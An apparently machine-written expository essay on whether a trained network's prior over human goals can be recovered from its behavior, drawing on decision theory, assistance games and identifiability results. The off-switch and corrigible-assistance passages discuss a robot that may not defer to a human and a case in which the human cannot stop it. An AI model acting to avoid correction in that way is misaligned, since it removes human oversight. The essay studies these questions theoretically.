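# Whether a trained network's prior over human goals can be identified from its behavior

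## What would it mean for a trained network to have a prior over human goals?

An artificial assistant usually has to act for a person without knowing exactly what that person wants. Bayesian decision theory, the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty, handles this by giving the assistant a prior, which is a probability distribution over the goals the person might have, before the person has said or done anything. The assistant revises these probabilities as it gets evidence, and takes the action that does best on average across the goals, weighted by their probabilities. Researchers who want assistants to ask questions and accept correction have built much of their theory on this approach.

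The assistants people use are trained neural networks. A network is a very large function from inputs to outputs, and training adjusts its parameters until the outputs score well. Usually nobody builds in an explicit distribution over human goals. If the network has such a prior, it has to be inferred from the network's behavior or internals, and it is not obvious that this can succeed or that a definite prior exists.

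### Choosing when the goal is uncertain

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses actions. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines it as a function that takes any finite history of states and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. An objective θ is one candidate for what the human wants, and it assigns a utility U(a,θ) to every action a. The prior p(θ) gives each objective a probability before any evidence from the human. The likelihood P(h|θ) is the probability that a human with objective θ would produce the words or actions h.

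Bayes' rule combines the last two. The posterior, meaning the probability of θ once h is in, is proportional to p(θ)P(h|θ). A Bayes-optimal assistant then chooses the action a that maximizes

Σ p(θ) P(h|θ) U(a,θ), summed over every θ.

Strictly, expected utility uses the posterior, which divides each term by the overall probability of h. That probability is the same for every action, so leaving it out never changes which action has the highest expected utility.

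Suppose an assistant tidying an office comes to a pile of papers. It can discard them, ask first, or leave them alone. Under θ1 the user wants the papers gone, and under θ2 wants them kept. The assistant's prior assigns θ1 a probability of 0.7.

| Action | Utility if θ1 (wants them gone) | Utility if θ2 (wants them kept) | Expected utility at p(θ1) = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | 4 | −6 | 1 |
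| Ask first | 3 | −1 | 1.8 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle row follows from the other two if the user answers truthfully and the interruption subtracts one unit. Its values are then 4 − 1 when the answer is yes and 0 − 1 when it is no. Asking is the best choice, even though the assistant thinks the papers should probably go.

Now suppose the user grumbles about the mess. A user who wants the papers gone would grumble with probability 0.9, and a user who wants them kept would do so with probability 0.3. The products of prior and likelihood are 0.63 and 0.09, so the posterior on θ1 is 0.875. Discarding now has an expected utility of 2.75, compared with 2.5 for asking, so the assistant throws the papers away. The payoffs and the prior are the same as before, so the decision changed because of the remark and the assistant's model of who makes such remarks.

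The sum in this set-up runs over a list of objectives. An observer who attributes a prior to a network has to supply that list, and a different list means a different prior. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, object that the usual models need the whole list in advance and hold the goal fixed, whereas a user who starts with "buy cake ingredients" may mention "no dairy" only after being asked a question. The prior also depends on which moment counts as "before any evidence". In a flight-booking task, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, treat the belief after each round as the prior for the next one. A chatbot that has already read a developer's standing instructions is in a similar position when the user's first message arrives,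 so anyone describing its prior has to specify which moment they mean.

### Assistance games and the off switch

An assistance game extends this kind of choice over time and adds a second player. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave it the form that most later work uses. In this game, θ is drawn from a prior that both players know. Only the human sees θ, but both players receive the reward it determines, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. The paper proves that at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's belief about θ, which is its posterior given what the human has done so far.

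This theorem shows that the belief is enough for optimal behavior, but a robot can behave optimally without computing it. A huge lookup table from histories to actions, with no probabilities in it, would get the same reward if its entries were right.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the best-known safety argument in this tradition. A robot can take an action worth U to the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait while the human decides whether to press the off switch. The robot is unsure of U. A rational human allows the action when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so waiting yields U or 0, whichever is larger. Waiting is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot believes U could be either positive or negative.

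If deferring were free, waiting would be worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, against 1 for discarding at once, an advantage of 1.8. The interruption subtracts 1, leaving 0.8, which matches the gap in the table between asking and discarding. As with the value of information in general, a free observation cannot lower the expected result for someone who uses it well. Waiting has this advantage only because the human's decision carries information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a switch that goes off at random, like a lightning strike, gives the robot no reason to prefer waiting.

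The robot's uncertainty matters more when the human is imperfect. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is only boundedly rational, the robot must be uncertain to leave its off switch alone, but uncertainty does not guarantee that it will.

How the robot's uncertainty is distributed also matters. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a human and a robot take turns placing blocks, and the human wants one of two shapes, A or B. At one point, placing a block to the side is the only sensible move for A, but one of two equally good moves for B. A robot that models the human as working alone therefore gives the sideways move a likelihood of 1 under A and 1/2 under B. If its prior on A is below 1/3, its posterior on A stays below 1/2 even after this move, which is the strongest evidence for A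 the human can give. The robot then finishes B, and a human who wanted A cannot stop it. A robot with a prior of 0.4 on A would have concluded from the same move that A was more likely. The two robots differ only in their priors, which is a good part of the reason for wanting to know a real assistant's prior.

### What training leaves behind

In all these models, the modeler specifies the prior, usually assumes that both players know it, and derives the behavior from it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* concedes that a commonly known prior is unlikely in practice.

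With a trained network the order is reversed, since we have the behavior but not the prior. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) offers a useful halfway case. The researchers trained assistants to help build houses in Minecraft without telling them which house the human had in mind. Each training episode drew its goal from a collection of houses, so training used a definite distribution over goals, within a space of more than 10^400 possible goals. The baseline was a network trained by PPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that makes a network more likely to repeat whatever earned reward. It had no component for guessing the goal, and it built almost nothing. The researchers' own system added an output that predicts the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house, and it used these predictions to plan ahead during training. It built about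 27 percent of the structure itself.

In one check, they turned planning off after training and let the network's action output choose alone, without using the explicit predictions. Performance stayed the same, so whatever the assistant had learned about likely houses was by then in its policy. The action and prediction outputs share most of one network, so they may well draw on a common internal estimate of the goal, but we can't tell from the score whether they do.

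Commercial chatbots are even less like the textbook account. Developers commonly train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which teaches the network to produce responses that human raters prefer. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this training does not encourage a model to stay uncertain about the user's goals, because aiming for a single highly rated answer leaves little room to ask a question. Ma and colleagues go further and say that current language-model agents do not reliably track such uncertainty.

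Even engineers who want an explicit prior have trouble writing one for open conversation. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that applies Bayes' rule to the user's possible intents and asks a question only when the expected benefit, minus a penalty for asking, exceeds the value of acting now. They note that a trustworthy model of the prior may not be available, so they have a language model propose a handful of possible intents and score how well each one fits the conversation. The assistant therefore applies Bayes' rule to a starting point supplied by a network whose own prior nobody has specified.

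### Three meanings of "the prior"

People use "the prior" to mean at least three different things, and a finding about one may not apply to the others.

The designer's prior is the uncertainty of the people who build the system. Marklund and colleagues adopt this reading. In an appendix, they argue that a prior the designer installs in an agent is part of the algorithm being evaluated, so it makes little sense to grade the agent's policy by that same prior. They instead evaluate the policy by the beliefs of the designer or a third party. On their account, people could in principle spell out their own preferences given enough time, and the designer's uncertainty about the reward is uncertainty about what the finished specification would contain. Someone could learn this prior by asking the designer without learning anything about the network.

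A system has an as-if prior if some prior, combined with some utilities and likelihoods, reproduces its behavior, whatever the mechanism. The lookup table above has one. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave a model 16 different prompts about the same uncertain fact, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, and tested whether one hidden number per case could predict the answers they had held back. For the most capable models, it ranked the held-back responses correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time. The study concerned beliefs about facts, not about what a user wants, but it shows that an as-if claim can amount to successful prediction of behavior the observer has not yet seen. Smolin and Wilder note that if the link from the hidden number to the answers can take any form, a single number can encode arbitrary behavior. The word "belief" is therefore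 informative only because of the restrictions on that link.

A represented prior is one that a system encodes in its internal states and uses to make choices. A hand-built Bayesian program stores this prior, p(θ), in a line of code. In a trained network, it would be a pattern of internal activity that tracks the probabilities of the objectives, and altering that pattern would change the network's choice.

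The flight-booking study involves all three senses of "prior". Tsvilodub and colleagues examined a language model that earlier researchers had trained to copy the recommendations of an explicit Bayesian assistant, which had a written prior over travelers' preferences. The copy agreed with its teacher on 84 percent of recommendations, compared with 69 percent for a sister model trained on the travelers' true choices. This is evidence that the copy is well described as acting as if it had the teacher's prior. It doesn't show whether the copy represents the teacher's beliefs because, as they stress, many different beliefs lead to the same policy. They had to look inside the network to investigate further.

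### What "identifiable" asks for

A quantity is identifiable if, under the stated assumptions, different values of it would always produce different data. If two priors lead to the same behavior in every situation the data cover, we cannot tell them apart by collecting more observations of those situations.

In the papers example, suppose an observer knows the payoffs and that the assistant is Bayes-optimal, and sees it ask before the user has given any hint. Asking beats leaving the papers when p(θ1) is above 1/4, and it beats discarding them when p(θ1) is below 5/6. The observer can therefore infer only that p(θ1) is between 1/4 and 5/6, which statisticians call partial identification. Seeing the assistant's choices at other known stakes would narrow the range.

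An observer of a real network, though, is given neither the utilities nor the prior, and a change in one can make up for a change in the other. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022), an economic theory paper, states the general result that traditional choice data cannot identify an agent's beliefs if the utility of an outcome may vary with the state of the world.

This problem already arises in an observation by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues. When they gave ordinary reasoning models more room to think before answering an ambiguous request, the models asked fewer clarifying questions. Perhaps the extra thought made the models surer of what the user meant. Or they may equally have come to see asking as more of a nuisance, without changing their view of the user. The researchers themselves think the models spent the extra effort on composing a better answer and did not consider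 whether to ask. If so, the drop in questions is not evidence about a prior.

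## When can a policy be described as Bayes-optimal?

Recovering a prior from behavior is hard when the utilities are also unknown, so suppose first that an observer knows the utilities and the likelihoods and can see the whole policy. Is there a prior under which this policy is optimal?

The complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, settles this question. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949) treats discrete and continuous data separately. *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1951) covers the case of finitely many distributions and decisions, which is the easiest to follow.

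The theorem starts by comparing policies without a prior. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well under every objective and better under at least one. A policy is admissible if no other policy dominates it. *Statistical Decision Theory* (Rougier, 2015) states that, for finite lists of objectives, actions and possible observations, a policy is admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal for some prior that gives every objective a positive probability. The theorem gets its name from the closely related fact that the Bayes-optimal policies form a complete class, meaning that every policy outside the set is dominated by one inside it.

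An observer can therefore know that a suitable prior exists without having found one. It is enough to know that nothing dominates the policy.

### The proof

If a policy is Bayes-optimal for a prior that gives every objective positive probability, no other policy dominates it. A dominating policy would do no worse under any objective and better under at least one. Since that objective has positive probability, the dominating policy would have higher expected utility, so the original policy could not have been optimal.

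The other direction is geometric. For each policy π and each objective θ, work out the expected utility

V(π,θ) = Σ P(h|θ) Σ π(a|h) U(a,θ),

where the outer sum runs over what the human might say or do and the inner sum over the actions. With k objectives, every policy becomes a point with k coordinates. (Statisticians usually work with losses and call this point a risk vector. A loss is a utility with its sign reversed.) In the papers example, before the user gives any hint, discarding is the point (4, −6), asking is (3, −1) and leaving is (0, 0).

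The system may also randomize. If it tosses a fair coin between discarding and leaving, its point is (2, −3), halfway between the points for those two policies. Mixing policies in all proportions fills in every line segment between achievable points, so the achievable points form a convex set. With two objectives and finitely many deterministic policies, this set is a polygon.

A point improves on v, the point of an admissible policy, if it is at least as high in every coordinate and higher in at least one. No achievable point does this, because the policy is admissible. The points that would improve on v form a convex region, as do the achievable points. The separating hyperplane theorem guarantees that a flat boundary fits between any two convex sets that do not overlap. Here the boundary passes through v, and it is a line if there are two objectives and a plane if there are three.

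Let w be the normal vector of this boundary, the arrow that meets it at right angles and points toward the improvements. Every achievable point u then satisfies

Σ w(θ) u(θ) ≤ Σ w(θ) v(θ).

No component of w can be negative, because the region of improvements extends upward without limit in every coordinate, and a negative component would put some improvements on the wrong side of the boundary. Dividing w by the sum of its components therefore gives non-negative numbers that add up to 1, which form a probability distribution over the objectives. If we treat this distribution as a prior, the inequality means that no policy has a higher expected utility than v, so the policy is Bayes-optimal for that prior.

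This argument still allows some probabilities to be zero. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020), which assigns weights to people instead of objectives, identifies a geometric condition under which strictly positive weights always exist. Polygons and their higher-dimensional counterparts meet this condition, so the finite theorem can guarantee a prior without zeros.

The proof compares whole policies without using Bayes' rule. The rule comes in afterwards, because a policy that maximizes expected utility overall must also pick the best action under the posterior after each observation with positive probability. Rougier proves this separately.

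An example with three options and two worlds shows why mixing matters. The options have payoffs (1, 10), (2, 2) and (10, 1), where each pair lists the payoff in the first world and then in the second. Neither outer option dominates the middle one, since each has a payoff of only 1 in one of the worlds. But a coin toss between them does, because its expected payoff is 5.5 in both worlds. The middle option is therefore not optimal under any prior. If p is the probability of the first world, the expected payoffs are 10 − 9p, 2 and 1 + 9p, so the middle option does at least as well as (1, 10) only if p is at least 8/9, and at least as well as (10, 1) only if p is at most 1/9. If the middle option's payoffs were (6, 6) instead, no mixture would dominate it, and it would be optimal for every p from 4/9 to 5/9.

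In this case, an expected-utility maximizer would reject a cautious compromise like (2, 2) no matter how uncertain it was, so choosing the compromise does not show that a system is very uncertain.

### How narrowly behavior fixes the prior

The theorem guarantees at least one prior, but usually many fit. For example, any prior from 1/4 to 5/6 is consistent with asking about the papers before any hint. Asking is a corner of the polygon, and many lines can touch a corner without cutting into the shape. Each of those lines corresponds to a prior. In the middle of an edge, only the line along that edge touches the polygon without cutting into it, so only one prior fits.

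The lecture notes *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* contain an example with both cases. Urn 1 holds 10 red, 20 blue and 70 green balls, and urn 2 holds 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. Someone draws one ball, and a player must guess the urn. A wrong guess costs 10 if the ball came from urn 1 and 6 if it came from urn 2. Guessing urn 1 only on seeing green is optimal for any prior on urn 1 between 6/41 and 6/11, or roughly 0.15 to 0.55. The rule with the lowest worst-case expected loss also guesses urn 1 on seeing blue, with probability 9/22. This randomized rule is optimal only if the prior is exactly 6/11, because a Bayesian has no objection to randomizing only when two actions tie. (Language models sample their outputs at random for reasons unrelated to ties, so this shortcut is of little use with them.)

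Varying the stakes is a more practical way to narrow the interval. Let c be the cost of interrupting the user about the papers, which has been 1 until now. Asking beats leaving when p(θ1) is at least c/4, and beats discarding when it is at most 1 − c/6. Suppose the assistant asks at a cost of 1 but discards the papers without asking at a cost of 2. Its prior must then lie between 2/3 and 5/6. If it also asks at a cost of 1.5, the upper limit falls to 3/4. An assistant with a prior of 0.7 would switch from asking to discarding at a cost of 1.8, and an observer could locate that switch as precisely as they liked by testing intermediate costs. Above a cost of 2.4, the lower limit exceeds the upper one, so no prior makes asking optimal.

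The user's remarks also provide variety. The likelihood of a grumble is still 0.9 under θ1 and 0.3 under θ2. Three actions after a grumble and three after silence make nine deterministic policies. Only five of them are optimal for any prior:

| After a grumble | After silence | Expected utility (θ1, θ2) | Optimal when p(θ1) is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | Leave | (0, 0) | 0 to 0.1 |
| Ask | Leave | (2.7, −0.3) | 0.1 to 0.625 |
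| Discard | Leave | (3.6, −1.8) | 0.625 to 0.7 |
| Discard | Ask | (3.9, −2.5) | 0.7 to 0.972 |
| Discard | Discard | (4, −6) | 0.972 to 1 |

The intervals differ greatly in width. If an assistant discards the papers after a grumble and otherwise leaves them alone, its prior can be identified to within 0.075, but if it asks after a grumble instead of discarding them, its prior could be almost anything below 0.625.

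The policy of always asking, whose point is (3, −1), is not in the table. An assistant that always leaves the papers after silence, and after a grumble discards them 40 percent of the time and asks the other 60 percent, gets (3.06, −0.9), which is better under both objectives. Asking is the best action only when the posterior odds on θ1 are between 1/3 and 5, a 15-fold range. A grumble multiplies the prior odds by 3 and silence divides them by 7, so the two posterior odds differ by a factor of 21 and cannot both fall in that range. Whatever the prior, some other action is therefore better than asking in at least one of the two cases.

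That conclusion holds only if the observer has the likelihoods right. If users who want the papers gone grumble with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, the posteriors are only a factor of 3.5 apart, and always asking is optimal for any prior from about 0.37 to 0.71. The theorem takes both the likelihoods and the utilities as given. If the observer had the utilities wrong, all of these intervals would move, and if the utilities may vary along with the prior, the intervals can become too wide to be useful.

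### When the observer cannot see the evidence

An observer may also not know what evidence the system has received, for example if they see an assistant's actions but not the files it has opened along the way. De Oliveira and Lamba (2025), in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, study an analyst who knows an agent's payoffs but not its prior or its information, and who asks whether some combination of prior and information would explain what the agent did.

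For a single choice, the answer is closely related to the complete class theorem. An action is optimal under some belief unless a mixture of other actions is strictly better in every state of the world. The test is more lenient when there are several steps. One of de Oliveira and Lamba's examples is a project that takes two rounds of investment, each costing 1, and returns 4 if conditions are good and nothing if they are bad. A chief executive who invests once and then pulls out loses 1 in either case, and would have lost nothing by staying out. The choice would still make sense if the executive received good news before the first round and bad news after it. Every possible sequence of choices in this example has an explanation of this kind.

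Data on many firms can still contradict the Bayesian account. Completing a good project gains 2 and pulling out loses 1. If more than two-thirds of firms invested and then pulled out, investing would have lost money on average, so they should have stayed out.

Another of De Oliveira and Lamba's examples resembles an assistant that delays in order to learn more. A firm must choose one of two technologies. The right one pays 5 and the wrong one pays 3, but waiting multiplies the payoff by a factor δ below 1. Waiting can yield at most 5δ, whereas tossing a coin at once yields 4 on average, whichever technology is right. No prior and stream of information can therefore justify waiting if δ is below 4/5, but an even prior and the prospect of learning the truth are enough to justify it otherwise. They prove more generally that no prior and information can explain a sequence of choices exactly when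 a single rule for deviating from it would be an improvement whatever the agent had learned. An observer can therefore reject the Bayesian hypothesis without knowing anything about the agent's evidence, but only because the payoffs are fixed and there are few possible states.

### Zero probabilities and infinite lists

The guarantee of a prior without zeros depends on the lists being finite. Suppose a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, and a forecaster must state a probability q of heads. The loss is (1 − q)² after heads and q² after tails. Answering 0 is admissible, since any other answer does worse with the coin that always lands tails. But a forecaster who gives the heads coin a prior probability of p does best by answering q = p, so only a prior of zero justifies answering 0. Raising q from 0 to a small ε adds only ε² to the loss with the tails coin and reduces it by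 almost 2ε with the heads coin, so for any positive p, some increase lowers the expected loss. If the forecaster could answer only in whole percentages, 0 would be optimal for any p up to 0.005, so a positive prior could justify it.

If a prior gives a goal zero probability, no amount of evidence can raise it under Bayes' rule, so the assistant would never come to believe that the user had that goal. A prior with zeros can also make a dominated policy Bayes-optimal. Suppose the assistant could shred the papers, with a utility of 4 if the user wants them gone and −8 otherwise. Under a prior that is certain of θ1, shredding ties with discarding and counts as Bayes-optimal, even though discarding dominates it. Che and colleagues show that the undominated points of a closed convex set are exactly those that remain after a sequence of maximizations, where each round breaks the ties left by the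 one before and the last round puts positive weight on every coordinate. Discarding meets this condition and shredding does not.

With infinitely many possible objectives, an admissible policy may not be Bayes-optimal under any prior. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) gives the example of estimating the mean of a normal distribution under squared error. In one dimension the sample average is admissible, but no prior makes it optimal; it is only the limit of the estimates that come from wider and wider priors. Statisticians have responded by accepting such limits, or by accepting "improper" priors, whose total probability is infinite. But Charles Stein showed that in several dimensions a limit of Bayes-optimal estimates can be inadmissible. Duanmu and Roy restore the link between admissibility and Bayes optimality by allowing priors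 with infinitely small probabilities. They also prove that ordinary priors are enough when the parameter space is compact (roughly, bounded and with no missing edges), the expected loss varies continuously over it, and no rival beats the policy by a fixed margin everywhere.

How much this matters for assistants depends on how the observer lists the goals. The theorem applies unchanged to the Minecraft experiment because the space of houses, though enormous, is finite, but open conversation has no obvious finite list of goals.

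### Training rarely ends at an optimum

To apply the theorem to a network, we must argue that the trained policy is admissible. We can also argue for Bayes-optimality directly, without the theorem. If every training episode draws its goal from a fixed distribution, and training finds the policy with the highest average reward, then that policy is Bayes-optimal with the training distribution as its prior. But training may not find that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues' baseline network was trained on such a distribution of goals, yet its policy of building almost nothing is very unlikely to be the best available for any sensible prior. Even perfect training doesn't constrain the policy on histories that never occur in training, because what the network would do there doesn't affect its average reward.

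Developers may not be able to replace a dominated policy even if they notice it, because, as Rougier points out, knowing that a policy is inadmissible does not reveal which policy beats it. Statisticians kept using maximum likelihood estimates after Stein showed that they can be inadmissible, and for a large network, training was already a search for a better policy.

A weaker premise, which is easier to believe, is that no rival beats the network's policy by more than ε under every objective at once. If this holds, there is a prior for which the policy's expected utility is within ε of the best possible. Duanmu and Roy call such a policy ε-Bayes. The proof for finite lists of objectives is the same as before, except that the region of improvements starts ε higher in every coordinate.

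But allowing actions within ε of the best one means that behavior constrains the prior less. Asking about the papers before any hint is within ε of the best action for any p(θ1) from (1 − ε)/4 to (5 + ε)/6. This interval grows from 0.25–0.83 when ε is 0 to about 0.13–0.92 when ε is 0.5. When ε is 1, the penalty for a single interruption, every prior from 0 to 1 is compatible with asking.

A tolerance can also produce an interval that looks more informative than it is. The assistant that always asks, whether or not the user grumbles, fits no prior exactly, but at a prior of 0.625 it falls short of the optimum by only 0.075. An observer who allows a shortfall of 0.1 would conclude that its prior lies between 0.6 and about 0.64. This interval is narrow only because the policy barely fits the model, and no prior would fit if the observer allowed a shortfall of only 0.07. An estimate of a network's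 prior therefore needs an accompanying measure of how well the policy fits the model.

### Enough possible worlds make any policy optimal

A more basic objection is that every policy may be Bayes-optimal for some prior. This is easy to arrange in the papers example if the observer distinguishes four worlds instead of two objectives with fixed likelihoods: the user wants the papers gone and grumbles, wants them gone and stays silent, wants them kept and grumbles, or wants them kept and stays silent. The likelihoods are then all 0 or 1, and the prior over the four worlds can produce any posterior after a grumble and, independently, any posterior after silence. If each world has probability 1/4, the posterior is 1/2 in both cases, so always asking becomes optimal. Each of the nine policies becomes optimal for some prior.

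Economists have met the same difficulty. *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021) analyzes a model of learning that data can refute, but shows that any beliefs that explain the choices could have come from Bayesian updating. Within that model, an observer therefore can't tell from people's choices whether they update by Bayes' rule or form their beliefs some other way.

Splitting the worlds cannot make an action optimal if it is bad under both objectives, such as throwing the papers on the floor. The observer has to add an objective under which the user wants papers on the floor. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, extend this move to any computable policy for AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward under a prior over all computable environments. For any such policy π, they construct an environment that behaves normally as long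 as the agent follows π and never gives reward again once the agent deviates.

Leike and Hutter then build a prior in which this punishing environment outweighs an ordinary mixture of environments by 1 to ε. The two behave identically while the agent obeys π, so experience never lowers the probability of the punishing environment. Departing from π earns reward only if the ordinary mixture is the truth. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, departing is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Obeying earns whatever π earns in the ordinary mixture, and if that is more than ε, obeying is the only optimal choice. They conclude that, for an agent with a finite lifetime, every policy is uniquely optimal for some prior.

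Admissibility doesn't narrow down the policies in this setting either, because every policy is admissible over the class of all computable environments. For any policy and any rival, there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent acts like the policy when the two first differ, and 0 forever if it acts like the rival. The rival does worse in that environment, so it cannot dominate the policy. Leike and Hutter note that the argument needs only simple environments with finitely many states.

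This objection works against the claim that a network acts as if it had some prior over some set of goals, because that claim excludes no policy. The objection doesn't work against a claim about a short list of objectives with stated utilities and likelihoods, which made four of the nine policies for the papers impossible. All of the claim's content comes from the observer's restrictions, so the observer has to be able to defend them.

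One possible defense is to require a simple prior. The prior that penalizes departures from π has to contain a description of π, so its description is at least as long as that of the policy it is meant to explain. A prior over two objectives, by contrast, is a single number that determines what the assistant should do at every cost of asking. But it is difficult to turn this contrast into a neutral rule. Leike and Hutter consider allowing only priors with short descriptions in some reference programming language, but they observe that this just moves the arbitrary choice to the language.

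### A prior can fit a policy that came from something else

Even a prior over a short and sensible list of objectives may have played no role in producing the policy. For example, Nash bargaining is a rule for two parties who must agree on an option. It selects the option with the largest product of their gains over what each would get without an agreement. Let the two parties be the objectives θ1 and θ2, with 0 as the value of no agreement, and let the available options be (10, 0), (0, 10) and any mixture of them. The rule selects an even mixture, worth (5, 5). A Bayesian would accept this mixture only with a prior of 1/2 on each objective, but the rule doesn't use a prior.

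If (0, 20) replaces (0, 10), the product is still largest for an even mixture, which is now worth (5, 10). A Bayesian is indifferent between (10, 0) and (0, 20) only if p(θ1) is 2/3, so the apparent prior has moved from 1/2 to 2/3, although neither objective has become more likely. The bargaining rule contains no probabilities of objectives, and the apparent prior is a by-product of the available options. The Bayesian and bargaining descriptions also fit many of the same policies. Che and colleagues prove that, when every undominated point gives each party more than it would get without agreement, any such point is also the outcome of a suitable sequence of Nash bargains.

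An observer could discover the difference by looking at both sets of options together. If each set comes up half the time, the bargaining rule averages (5, 7.5). Always taking (10, 0) from the original set and (0, 20) from the new one would average (5, 10), which dominates (5, 7.5). So the policy that combines the bargaining rule's two choices is not Bayes-optimal, even though each choice is Bayes-optimal on its own.

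*Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* gives a similar case from statistics. To estimate how often a coin lands heads from n tosses, a cautious statistician may use the rule that minimizes the largest possible expected squared error. This rule is Bayes-optimal for a Beta prior with both parameters equal to √n/2. With 4 tosses, that prior treats every bias of the coin as equally likely, and with 100 tosses it is concentrated around one-half. But a person's beliefs about a coin should not depend on how many times they plan to toss it. Someone who saw the statistician work only with samples of 100 would see a consistent Bayesian who strongly expected fair coins, and would badly mispredict the statistician's estimates from a sample of 4.

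## Why does behavior not separate the prior from the utilities?

In the papers example, the observer calculated every interval for the prior from payoffs it already knew. Without known payoffs, observing the assistant more would not help identify the prior, because the assistant makes the same choices if an objective becomes less probable and mistakes under it become proportionally more serious.

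### Trading probability against stakes

Start with a Bayes-optimal assistant that has prior p(θ), utilities U(a,θ) and likelihoods P(h|θ). For each objective, choose any positive number c(θ), multiply all the utilities under that objective by it, and divide the objective's probability by it:

U′(a,θ) = c(θ) U(a,θ)

p′(θ) = p(θ) / (K c(θ)), where K = Σ p(θ)/c(θ).

Dividing by K makes the new probabilities add up to 1. For any action a and any evidence h,

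Σ p′(θ) P(h|θ) U′(a,θ) = (1/K) Σ p(θ) P(h|θ) U(a,θ),

because c(θ) cancels in every term. K does not depend on the action or the evidence, so both versions of the assistant rank the actions in the same order, whatever the human has said or done. Adding a constant to all the utilities under one objective makes no difference either, since it raises every action's total by the same amount. The argument also covers long conversations, with whole policies in place of single actions, as long as the human's objective stays fixed throughout.

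Setting c(θ) = p(θ)/q(θ) turns p into any prior q that gives every objective nonzero probability.

The assistant with the papers had a prior of 0.7 on θ1, the objective of a user who wants them gone. Keeping θ1's payoffs fixed, the observer can raise this prior to 0.95 without changing the behavior by multiplying θ2's payoffs by 57/7 (about 8.14), or lower it to 0.1 by dividing them by 21. Leaving the papers alone is worth 0 in every version. In each pair of numbers below, the first is for discarding the papers and the second is for asking.

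| Prior on θ1 | Payoffs under θ2 | Expected utility before any hint | Posterior on θ1 after a grumble | Expected utility after a grumble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −6, −1 | 1, 1.8 | 0.875 | 2.75, 2.5 |
| 0.95 | −48.86, −8.14 | 1.36, 2.44 | 0.983 | 3.09, 2.81 |
| 0.1 | −0.29, −0.05 | 0.14, 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.79, 0.71 |

All three versions ask at first. A grumble is three times as likely under θ1 as under θ2, and all three versions discard the papers after hearing one.

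These assistants have very different beliefs and utilities. The one with a prior of 0.95 is almost sure that the papers should go, but its utilities assign a very large loss to discarding them wrongly. The one with a prior of 0.1 still gives a probability of 0.75 to the user wanting the papers kept, even after the grumble, and it throws them away because its utilities assign almost no loss to that mistake. Anyone responsible for the assistant would want to know which description is right, but its choices are the same under both.

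Further remarks from the user don't help separate the prior from the utilities, because each remark multiplies the odds on θ1 by the same factor in every version. The odds in the second row therefore stay 57/7 times the odds in the first.

The choices do constrain the product of probability and stakes. In every row, the probability of θ1 times the gain from rightly discarding the papers is 14/9 of the probability of θ2 times the loss from wrongly discarding them. An observer who learned this ratio exactly would still know only that p(θ1) is neither 0 nor 1.

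Varying the penalty for an interruption does not identify the prior without an assumption about how large that penalty is under each objective. If it is the same under both, an assistant with a prior of 0.7 switches from asking to discarding when the penalty reaches 1.8. In the 0.95 version, the penalty is 8.14 times as large under θ2 as under θ1, and that assistant also switches when the penalty under θ1 reaches 1.8.

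If the utility scales are free, the complete class theorem places much weaker limits on the prior. Whether one policy dominates another depends on comparisons within each objective, so rescaling cannot change which policies are admissible. With finite lists, every admissible policy is therefore Bayes-optimal for every prior without zeros, provided the scales are chosen to suit that prior. The four policies for the papers that no prior could justify still cannot be justified. But the assistant that discards the papers after a grumble and otherwise leaves them alone is no longer limited to a prior between 0.625 and 0.7. With different scales, its prior could lie between 0.931 and 0.95, or in a similar band almost anywhere else.

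The derivation holds the likelihoods fixed, but some models of human behavior compute them from the utilities, for instance by assuming that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In those models, rescaling an objective also changes the likelihoods, unless the observer adjusts how error-prone it assumes the human is under that objective.

### Savage's uniqueness claim

A famous theorem seems to say that none of this can happen. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage described an agent who chooses among acts, where an act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. Savage listed axioms for the agent's preferences and proved that an agent who satisfies them ranks each act f by

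Σ p(s) u(f(s)), summed over the states s.

The theorem's uniqueness clause says that the probability distribution p is unique and that only the zero and unit of the utility function u are arbitrary. If this held without qualification, an agent's bets would reveal its beliefs.

Two of Savage's axioms are meant to keep the value of a consequence from depending on the state. P3 requires the agent to rank consequences in the same order whichever event has happened, except for "null" events, which never affect the agent's choices. P4 requires an agent who prefers betting on one event to betting on another to keep that preference whatever the prize.

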